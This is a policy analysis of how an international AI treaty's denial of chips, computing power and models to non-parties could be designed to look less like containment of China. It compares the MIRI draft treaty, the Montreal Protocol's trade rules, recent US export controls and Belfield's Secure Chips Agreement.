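# Treaty Design Features That Could Make AI Denial Measures Less Like Containment

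## What AI denial measures are and why outsiders see containment

A denial measure is a rule that withholds AI chips, chipmaking equipment, computing power or models from a state or a buyer. The best-known examples are American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some advocates of an international agreement on AI would write a similar rule into a treaty, letting members trade AI hardware with one another while denying it to non-parties (states that have not joined). The rule is meant to stop non-parties from continuing work that members have agreed to limit. But non-parties, especially China, may see it as an attempt to hold them back and refuse to join for that reason.

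Proposals to address this problem draw on five design features. Access could depend on a state's conduct rather than its identity. China could help write the treaty as a founding member. A fund could cover the cost of complying, as one does under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The treaty could promise members access to safe AI, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. A neutral body could run the restrictions. Each feature changes denial in some way, so judging them requires some understanding of how denial works and what Beijing objects to about it.

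### What suppliers can withhold

An AI chip is a processor built for the huge numbers of matrix multiplications needed to train and run a model. Developers link thousands of them together to train a leading system. Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, and the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Chipmaking equipment comes a step earlier in the supply chain. Chips have a working life of a few years, so cutting off sales has an effect fairly soon, but the effect fades once sales resume. A state that owns the equipment can keep making chips for much longer.

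A company can also rent computing power from a data centre abroad, without any chip crossing a border. That leaves model weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that are set during training and make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

Denying access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment is possible because so few firms make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), describes this concentration. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, has around 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced logic chips, and most AI chips are made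 with versions of one TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

A government with authority over any one of these firms can interrupt supply to many buyers. The United States is best placed to do so because Nvidia is American and most of the other main firms are in friendly countries. Scher and colleagues' plan depends on the supply chain being narrow, but they concede that China has its own domestic chain, which already produces some notable AI chips.

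Rented computing is harder to withhold, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to cover it. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. The unit multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100 chips. Chips already installed can fall under the rule later if the data centre takes on such a customer.

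Weights have no such bottleneck. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using the many models whose weights are already public, so they would only limit how much further anyone may train them. The United States is also not the only supplier, since people anywhere can download Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen and those from DeepSeek.

### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

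The standard model for a treaty that shuts out non-parties is Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. From 1990, parties had to stop importing the original controlled substances, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and aerosols, from non-parties. From 1993, they also had to stop exporting them to non-parties. The article also extended the import ban to a list of products containing the substances and committed parties to discourage the export of technology for making them. Non-parties that could show they were keeping to the limits anyway were exempt.

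The export ban cuts off an outsider's supply, while the import ban cuts off its customers and so removes the profit in staying outside the treaty to make CFCs for countries that have given them up. Without the import ban, production could have moved to any country that declined to sign.

AI has a similar leak. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but enforced nothing elsewhere, they estimated that the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These figures are rough, but the reasoning behind them would apply to a non-party of any nationality. That reasoning is the best argument that a treaty can deny chips to outsiders without aiming to weaken anyone in particular.

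### What an AI version would look like

The MIRI draft, the most detailed text available, bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and puts runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision. These are training compute thresholds, which trigger rules based on how much arithmetic a training run uses. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. This limit reflects the draft's estimate that 16 H100s running at half capacity would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

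Article I lets only parties own AI chips and chip factories that could be dangerous without supervision, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Article VI sets trade rules to implement this. A Coalition Technical Body tracks and authorises sales. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, sits above that body and decides by consensus.

| What is for sale | To a party | To a non-party |
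|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption; the Executive Council must agree | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for them | No restriction under Article VI | Only with the technical body's authorisation |
| Rented computing in a party's data centres | Allowed, under monitoring | Allowed, under monitoring |

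A presumption of denial means that requests are refused unless someone makes a good case for an exception. The authors treat equipment more strictly than chips, even between members, because they worry about a state that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws. They are more lenient on rented computing than BIS now is, although they suggest that parties could later bar non-parties from the cloud, and from using AI models over the internet, "if need be".

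Outsiders may face more than a refusal to sell. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes Article XII, which authorises "protective actions" when there is credible evidence that a state or group is trying to build superintelligence. These begin with trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. In extreme cases they include targeted cyber or military action, which the Executive Council reviews and parties may use only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives.

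Protective action depends on what a state is doing, but the trade rule depends on whether it has signed. A non-party that trains nothing larger than a hobbyist's model therefore faces the same presumption of denial as one racing for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues regard this as an inducement, since lawful possession of chips becomes a benefit of joining, but outsiders could just as well see it as a penalty for refusing.

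Their list of precedents will not help reassure anyone. They cite the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but also CoCom, the committee through which the Western bloc coordinated its Cold War export controls against the Communist bloc, including controls on semiconductors. They call the recent American chip controls "especially relevant". A Chinese negotiator would see two measures on that list aimed at Beijing's own side.

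### The charge in Beijing's words

Containment is a policy of limiting a rival's power, rather than limiting a dangerous activity no matter who carries it out. Chinese officials have complained of containment for years, usually using the word "suppress". In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government claimed that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. It opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.

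The cloud rule revived these complaints. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters on 17 November 2026 that Washington "unreasonably suppresses the development of China's high-tech industries", and called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that American law was reaching into China's dealings with third countries. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, which carries his remarks, also quotes a Shanghai academic, Chen Hong, on the American policy of "technological containment against China". The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same day and asked Washington to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

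Beijing applies the word to lost customers as well as lost supplies. When Washington ordered its civilian agencies in October to stop using AI products from Chinese companies, the commerce ministry accused it of abusing "administrative means to suppress Chinese enterprises", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). An AI treaty that copied the import half of Article 4 would draw the same complaint.

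Another objection is to who writes the rules. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's analysis of that body, which was founded in July 2026 with 29 member states. The analysis contrasts it with an American approach of export controls, small exclusive groups and "technology bloc formation". The summary also cites China's position at the UN that a few developed countries must not dictate the world's AI rules. A treaty that began among chip-producing states and then refused chips to the rest would fit this description almost exactly.

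All these statements come from the Chinese government or from media and institutes that echo it, and they respond to American controls because no treaty exists yet. China also uses denial itself. After the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China answered with sweeping controls on rare earths, and the two governments later shelved both. So the complaint is partly a bargaining position. It could still be correct, and the text of the November rule gives it some support. The location of the customer's headquarters triggers the licence requirement. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide, adds that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the recipient is an American company that reports monthly. The only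 exception based on use covers recommendation systems for shops and social media. Otherwise the rule depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, and hardly at all on how it uses that power.

### Washington's reasons

The United States officially justifies its chip controls on security grounds. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, which announced tighter controls in October 2023, cites "National Security Concerns Posed by PRC Military Modernization" in its subtitle. A chip that trains a chatbot can also be used for weapons design or intelligence work, and an exporter cannot track what happens to it after delivery. On this view, the rule names countries because the danger lies in what particular governments would do with the chips. The restricted list does follow an existing American list of arms-embargoed destinations, which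 includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others.

American officials have also been open about wanting to stay ahead. In December 2024 BIS credited its controls with having "hindered the PRC's ability" to produce advanced semiconductors and AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump has suggested Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Trump's remark is the most telling because it implies that the chips could be sold once America had something better, whether or not they had become any safer in Chinese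 hands.

On 1 December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said, "We are not pursuing the strangulation of China," but insisted on "a favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Many in Washington equate security with keeping the lead, so they do not treat the two as separate motives. That is understandable for a great power, but it at least partly meets the definition of containment, and Beijing has good reason to notice. A treaty that includes these controls will also attract that suspicion, however sincere its drafters are about superintelligence.

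### Where matters stand in December 2026

No AI treaty with denial measures against non-parties exists, and none is under public negotiation. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will for their proposed treaty was missing. Trump and Xi Jinping ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). They did agree to a bilateral dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a plan for a channel to communicate about serious incidents, according to a White House fact sheet described in Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) Two months later, the channel was still in development (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence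 Incidents*). As of mid-November, the first session of the dialogue was expected but had not yet taken place (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the cloud rule came out. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. The American broadcaster VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. One analyst told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

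The denial is partial, since Washington licenses sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, but withholds the Blackwell generation above it. Pressure to tighten the controls is growing. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and an analyst quoted by CNA expects Beijing to treat that as a red line. A truce on tariffs runs out on 10 January 2027.

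Slowing AI down is not on the agenda, still less the halt that MIRI has in mind. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI or anything that would "stifle" it, though he also told Fox News that he and Xi both favour moderate rules for safety. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and China's commerce ministry speaks of giving equal emphasis to development and security.

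### Four parts of enforcement strength

A feature that makes denial look less like containment may also make it less effective, so some measure of effectiveness is needed. Enforcement strength consists of coverage, the loss imposed on outsiders, consistency of application and detection of evasion. The American controls provide an example of each.

Coverage is the share of supply that falls under the rule. Until November, American controls covered chips that crossed into China but mostly not those that Chinese firms rented elsewhere. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If that is right, the old rule missed a large part of the computing power it was meant to control.

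The loss to outsiders is what they give up by staying out, after finding whatever substitutes they can. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200s it may buy because it is trying to build its own line of chips, and that it is probably many years behind. He has reasons to make the policy sound effective. But a buyer that leaves permitted chips unbought either has something else to use or accepts the loss for the sake of independence. Either way, threatening to withhold H200s would do little to bring it into a treaty.

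Consistency means treating similar cases alike, regardless of who is asking or what else is happening at the time. According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*, Bessent has said that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China, but the Commerce Department had not done so. The company says it complies with the law. Trump put off tougher chip limits before flying to Shenzhen, telling reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." Lapses like these weaken the rule and make denial look like something to trade at a summit.

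Detection is the ability to notice when someone evades the rule. In November, a former OpenAI researcher, Will DePue, claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all built their latest models on Blackwell chips, which no one may export to China. He may be wrong, and even if he is right, it is unclear whether the firms smuggled the chips or rented them abroad. Scher and colleagues think inspectors and intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents and probably one of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. The 750-chip threshold in the American cloud rule falls in the range where detection is uncertain, which may be why BIS relies on paperwork and makes suppliers treat a data centre that will not identify its customers as a warning sign. A treaty could give inspectors access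 to its members' data centres, but to monitor states outside the treaty, members would have to rely on sales records and their intelligence services.

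## Access rules based on conduct and applied equally to all states

Under the MIRI draft, a state gets access to chips by signing. A treaty could instead use a conduct-based criterion, which bases access on what a state does and applies equally to every state, regardless of its identity, alliances or current AI capability (some proposals call this capability-neutral). If China met the criterion, it would get chips while remaining a rival of the United States, which a containment policy could not allow.

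The mechanism has four steps. The treaty publishes a test, for example that nobody in the country trains a model above a stated size without inspectors present. A state that wants supplies submits evidence that it passes. A designated body decides whether it does, and who should sit on that body is a separate, large question. Suppliers then deliver or refuse. Governments first ran a procedure like this in 1992, under the Montreal Protocol.

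### How Montreal treats outsiders that comply

Article 4, paragraph 8 of the protocol lets members trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that state in full compliance and the state has submitted data to show it. An earlier wording published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) covered only imports from such a state. The amended paragraph also covers exports, so a compliant non-party can buy controlled chemicals from members as well as sell to them.

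Under the current text of UNEP's *Article 4*, an outsider qualifies for the trade exemption only if it complies with Article 4 itself as well as with the limits on production and consumption. It must therefore refuse to trade with outsiders that do not comply, which keeps it from becoming a route around the restrictions. The exemption does not cover technology, so members must still discourage its export and give no new subsidies or export credits for plants that would make the controlled substances. A compliant outsider may be allowed to buy the chemicals but should not expect help in building a factory. The MIRI draft separates chips from chipmaking equipment for a similar reason. Trade under the exemption "may be permitted", so an outsider that meets the conditions is eligible to be supplied but has no right to be.

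*Decision IV/17C* (1992), in the environmental law database ECOLEX, sets out how the first round worked. A non-party had until 31 March 1993 to notify the protocol's secretariat that it was in full compliance and to send supporting data. If it did, members could provisionally keep exporting to it until the next annual meeting. Meanwhile, the secretariat passed the data to the Implementation Committee, a standing committee of member states, and the parties made a final decision after considering its comments. Non-parties could therefore receive supplies before their compliance was reviewed, which was tolerable for refrigerants because a few months of mistaken trade does little harm.

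UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* exempted Colombia even sooner, from 1 January 1993, the day the export ban began, until the treaty entered into force for it. A year later the parties reminded states outside the treaty that the trade restrictions applied to all of them, but UNEP's *Decision V/3* extended the exemption for Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey until the next meeting, on condition that they sent in data for 1993. Poland and Turkey did so, but in UNEP's *Decision VI/4* the parties asked them for another set by March 1995, so they had to prove their compliance again after about a year.

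*The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) reports that by the end of 1995 the committee had considered data from 22 states and accepted the data from 13 as good enough for an exemption, so the test did turn some applicants away. However, Victor found that the committee had never checked whether any reported figures were true, although it had the authority to do so. The secretariat looked at whether incoming numbers were reasonable, but its reports to the committee dealt only with missing data. Poland, which had passed in 1993 and 1994, was one of five countries that reported in 1995 that they were about to fall out of compliance. Its earlier figures may have been honest, since a stricter deadline was about to arrive, but the episode shows how quickly a finding can go out of date.

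Most of the exempted states were already in the process of joining. The four countries of 1993 had asked for more time to finish ratifying an amendment to the protocol. Article 4 defines non-parties separately for each substance, so a state that has accepted the original treaty but not a later amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals that the amendment controls. UNEP's *Decision XXIV/2* dealt with seven such states in 2012, including Kenya, Ecuador and Haiti, which had told the secretariat that ratification was under way. The committee had not specifically considered six of them for an exemption, and the parties relied on its general report that those six were in compliance. UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists similar decisions for Belgium, Portugal and Tajikistan, so rich states needed the clause too.

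None of these cases involved a powerful state that kept to the limits but refused on principle to sign. Paragraph 8 has mainly spared states from punishment when their parliaments were slow to ratify. This is useful, but it leaves open whether the clause could keep a reluctant China within the limits.

Evidence would also be harder to get for AI. Ozone officials needed figures for production, imports and exports, which customs offices collect anyway. A training run happens inside a building, and a non-party could leave it out of its report. Scher and colleagues propose that parties register every chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, update the register every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips and accept continuous on-site verification. A non-party that wanted an exemption would have to accept nearly all of this, so it would have most of the duties of membership and little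 say in running the treaty.

Taiwan might welcome that arrangement. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes it an awkward signatory to any treaty that includes Beijing. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is outside the NPT but still lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities, under an agreement with the agency and the United States. They suggest something similar for AI. Their draft therefore needs a place for non-members that follow the rules, but its trade article does not provide one.

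### Sorting countries by name

The United States took the opposite approach in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, when BIS published a Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion that sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. More than 100 countries in between were each limited to about 50,000 H100-equivalents up to 2027, with larger allowances for approved companies and for governments that signed security agreements with Washington.

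Some of those allowances depended on conduct, since a company could win approval by meeting security standards. But the tiers were lists of countries, and the rule offered no clear route from the middle tier to the top. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore were all in the middle. The tiers split the European Union, whose members share a single market and could hardly stop chips from moving between them. Several middle-tier governments objected, even though they were friendly to Washington.

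BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and hurt relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Chip companies had lobbied hard against the rule, and the administration also worried that customers subject to caps would turn to Chinese suppliers. The administration had no objection to limiting China, but it withdrew the ranking partly because of how other countries felt about being ranked.

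BIS promised a replacement, but the result by December 2026 is a patchwork. The administration negotiated with buyers one at a time, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed firms in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The administration also licenses the H200 to China, and with the cloud rule of November 2026 it returned to something like a list of names. Buyers can find published requirements in some of these rules, but they have to negotiate for the largest deals.

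Named lists need no inspectors, and a customs officer can apply one in seconds. A conduct test costs more to run, takes longer, and may produce unwelcome results. Anyone proposing one has to show that the gain in legitimacy justifies these drawbacks.

### The chemical weapons treaty and the supplier club

A treaty and an informal club both control trade in chemicals, so the two methods can be compared directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much legitimate industry uses them. Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, only to other members. Since April 2000 the same has been true of Schedule 2, which covers precursors with modest commercial uses. Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in bulk, can still go to a non-party if the recipient's government certifies that the buyer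 will not use them for weapons or pass them on. The rules are therefore stricter for more dangerous chemicals, and a non-party's access to Schedule 3 chemicals depends on assurances about conduct.

These limits applied to any state that stayed out, and would have applied even to the United States, which had done the most to promote the treaty. American chemical companies lobbied for the convention, warning that they could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the United States became a non-party. The Senate approved it only five days before it came into force. This is a good test of an equal rule, because the limits threatened a powerful member of the Western alliance in the same way as an isolated state.

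The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran that were made partly with ingredients bought from Western firms. Its members, now 42 countries and the European Union, agree on common lists of chemicals, equipment and biological materials. Each member runs its own licensing system, tells the others when it refuses an export and avoids selling what another member has refused to export. The group has no treaty and admits new members by consensus.

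The group's controls also apply to exports to members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Developing states, notably Iran, object to this. Article XI of the convention bars parties from maintaining restrictions on peaceful chemical trade that are incompatible with their obligations. Critics call the group discriminatory. They argue that a state that has joined, declared its industry and admitted inspectors has done what the treaty requires, and that a group of mostly rich countries should not impose a further test of its own. The group's members reply that Article I forbids them to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, so they must check where sensitive goods are going, and that they refuse only a small share of requests.

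Both sides have a point, and the argument has lasted for decades because the treaty never settled it. In 2021, China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution that complained of undue restrictions on peaceful exports to developing countries. India, which once criticized supplier clubs, joined one, the Australia Group, in 2018. India's shift suggests that part of the complaint is about being excluded from the groups that make the rules, which a fairer test for access would not fix on its own.

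Chip-producing states would face the same temptation under an AI treaty. If the treaty promised supply to every state that met its conduct rules, and the chip producers then formed their own committee to decide which states they really trusted, Beijing would judge the treaty by the committee's decisions.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a way to turn the American controls into a rule based on conduct. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for the most powerful AI systems and check whether states apply them. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. The model is Article III of the NPT, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards.

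A state would qualify by verifiably committing to regulate its largest training runs in line with the safeguards and to track its advanced chips. A state that failed to qualify could comply later and reapply. The agreement would not restrict ordinary computing. Belfield and his co-authors estimated in earlier work that the chips in question are under 1 per cent of all high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Only a handful of producer states would have to take part, and he thinks others would join to secure their supply of chips. He argues that buyers could not avoid the rules by stockpiling, because each generation of chips becomes outdated so quickly.

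He would build this in four phases:

1. Producers give advanced chips unique identifiers and record their transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, and auditors check them at random.
3. Chips carry hardware features that could verify their location, limit how they are networked or allow remote enforcement.
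4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

Belfield admits that a ban gives outsiders a reason to smuggle chips, find ways of training with fewer of them and build their own supply chains. He also accepts that the agreement, like the NPT, could be criticised for unfairly dividing states into those that may possess a dangerous capability and those that may not, and that it could look like further antagonism towards China. He expects resentment from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which were large buyers without strong AI regulation when he wrote.

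He replies to the last point that existing controls already cut China off from advanced chips, whereas his agreement "at least provides a path for loosening this restriction" if China can give verifiable assurances. He adds that critics have to take into account that the controls have bipartisan support in Washington and will last for the foreseeable future. A conditional offer is better than a flat refusal, which is the best argument for a conduct-based rule, even for people who don't care how China feels about it.

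The details of his plan weaken the reply. He thinks the agency will more likely consist of American allies, without China, because of the general hostility between the two powers, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. China would then have to pass a test that the other side designs and judges. The first three phases tighten the existing identity-based controls, initially to keep the allies' leverage over advanced hardware, which he calls a "chokehold". The conduct test comes only in the fourth phase. The early phases would look like containment to Beijing, and nothing would oblige Washington to proceed to the fourth.

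Washington now licenses some advanced chips to China without asking for safeguards, so a Chinese official could reasonably prefer looser controls won through summit diplomacy to a test that brings inspectors into Chinese data centres. The test would be attractive only if passing it brought better chips than bargaining does.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) also proposes an international body to judge states, but with a different penalty. Its International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or individual AI projects, for compliance with international oversight standards. Each government would still license and supervise its own developers, and the organisation would check whether it was doing so. The plan extends a familiar domestic regime of standards, licences and legal liability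 to the world.

Jurisdictions that fail certification would face trade restrictions. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also restrict exports of specialised hardware to those jurisdictions, and the organisation could require both restrictions for certification. This resembles Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, which requires members, and non-members that want an exemption, to join the embargo. The scheme also borrows from the bodies that set rules for civil aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with inadequate controls on money laundering.

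*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, presents certifying jurisdictions as a response to the patchwork of rules that many of them had begun to write. Certification suits that situation because China and the United States could both pass with quite different laws if each met the minimum. It would also be less intrusive than inspecting every laboratory. Its weakness is that a government can have good rules but enforce them badly, or spare favoured companies. The certifier would therefore have to examine enforcement, and states are more protective of their enforcement than of their statutes.

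The import ban makes the proposal matter for China. Denying chips hurts a state less as its own chip industry improves, but losing export markets hurts it no matter what chips it has. Beijing would therefore fight the ban harder, and it has already objected to Washington telling its agencies to stop buying Chinese AI. The ban would also be difficult to police. Customs officers can identify a refrigerator that contains CFCs, but they cannot tell from a shirt whether the factory used an uncertified model to plan its shifts. A workable version would probably start with AI services and a short list of products, much as the Montreal Protocol listed products that contained the controlled chemicals.

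The title refers only to civilian AI, which leaves another gap. A jurisdiction could regulate its companies perfectly while its armed forces trained whatever models they liked, and rivals would worry most about the armed forces.

### When the same rule weighs differently

A rule that names no country can still favour some. The MIRI draft is a useful example because it sets numerical thresholds. For every party, it bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires supervision from 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, so they count operations instead.

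The ban's threshold would be lower than the training compute developers had already used. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the threshold. Under the draft, their owners could keep running them and train them further by up to 10^23 FLOP, but no one could train another model above the threshold.

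The same limit would therefore leave states in three different positions. American companies would keep the largest models but lose the chance to extend their lead, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge the agreement gives up. Chinese companies would keep models somewhat behind those and could not close the gap by training larger ones. A country that had trained nothing above the limit would never be allowed to. It could download DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, but it could not train its own equivalent and would have no claim on the closed American models.

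The NPT openly favors states that acquired nuclear weapons early. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and nothing a state has done since can change its class. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. India tested in 1974 and has never joined. A cap on new AI training that leaves old models in use would also favor states that already have them, though less severely, because people can copy a public model but not a warhead. China would be among the favored states, as it is under the NPT, so complaints about a closed club would come more from India or the Gulf states than from China.

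The draft also gives some privileges to named states. A training run in the supervised band needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A French or Brazilian laboratory would thus need permission from both powers to train a model a hundredth the size of GPT-4, which at 2 × 10^23 FLOP falls well inside the band. The arrangement is therefore not capability-neutral, regardless of its thresholds.

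A fixed compute threshold also allows more capability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as developers find better methods. If this continues for t years, a run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve what would have taken 10^24 × 3^t FLOP at the start, and a cluster of 16 / 3^t H100s will do the work that once needed 16.

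| Years after the rule starts | What a run at the 10^24 limit is worth in starting-year FLOP | Cluster that matches 16 H100s in the starting year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 0.2 |

On this trend, a legal run would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months and GPT-4 in under three years. After a little over four years, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no supervision, would match the abilities the treaty banned at the outset. If the trend has held since R1 came out, a laboratory could already reproduce R1's abilities in December 2026 with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the limit. The trend is an average, and a single invention can bring faster progress. Scher and colleagues cite a finding that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of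 about seven.

Drift makes the rule fairer because latecomers can catch up with the models that the leaders trained before the cap, which narrows the gaps between the three groups. It also makes the rule less safe, because everyone gains abilities that the treaty was written to prevent. To keep capability constant, the parties would have to divide the thresholds by three each year. The safety case for these cuts is strong, but they would make the original hierarchy permanent, because no latecomer could ever train models as capable as those the leaders already have.

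Scher and colleagues would limit the drift by restricting research into better training methods. They would also let the head of the technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, after which the American and Chinese members of the Executive Council must agree. A laboratory could therefore find itself in breach overnight without having changed anything. A treaty can reduce the resentment this causes by publishing the formula for each adjustment in advance and by letting states that lose permission to train use existing models on stated terms. Belfield instead starts with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and expects it to rise so that it covers only a few of the largest systems, which burdens fewer states but allows the race to continue.

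### What happens to enforcement

Conduct-based access rules would probably improve coverage, because sellers that can keep their law-abiding customers have less reason to lobby against the rules, and producer states have less reason to leave them. For this to work, an exempt outsider would have to accept the Montreal condition and refuse to resell to states that fail the test. Otherwise, those states would get chips through whichever outsider had the cleanest record.

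Equal treatment should also mean testing members' conduct. The Montreal Protocol required non-members to prove their compliance before they could trade, but Victor found that its Implementation Committee had no power to make members' trade depend on compliance. Some members that doubted their own ability to comply had resisted a stronger procedure. An AI treaty with the same asymmetry would let a member that cheated keep buying chips while a compliant non-member had to prove its compliance first. That would give both China and anyone trying to stop a dangerous training run reason to object.

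Exempting states that comply without joining has a mixed effect on the loss to outsiders. Victor thinks the threat of trade restrictions helps explain why so many countries joined the Montreal Protocol. An exemption removes that threat for compliant outsiders and leaves them with fewer reasons to sign, pay or help with inspections. But the aim of an AI treaty is to stop certain activities, and an outsider that stops them and lets inspectors confirm it fulfills most of that aim. A state that does not comply loses as much as before, but it can end the loss by complying, which gives it a reason to change. With or without the exemption, the restrictions have little influence on a state that has adequate chips of its own.

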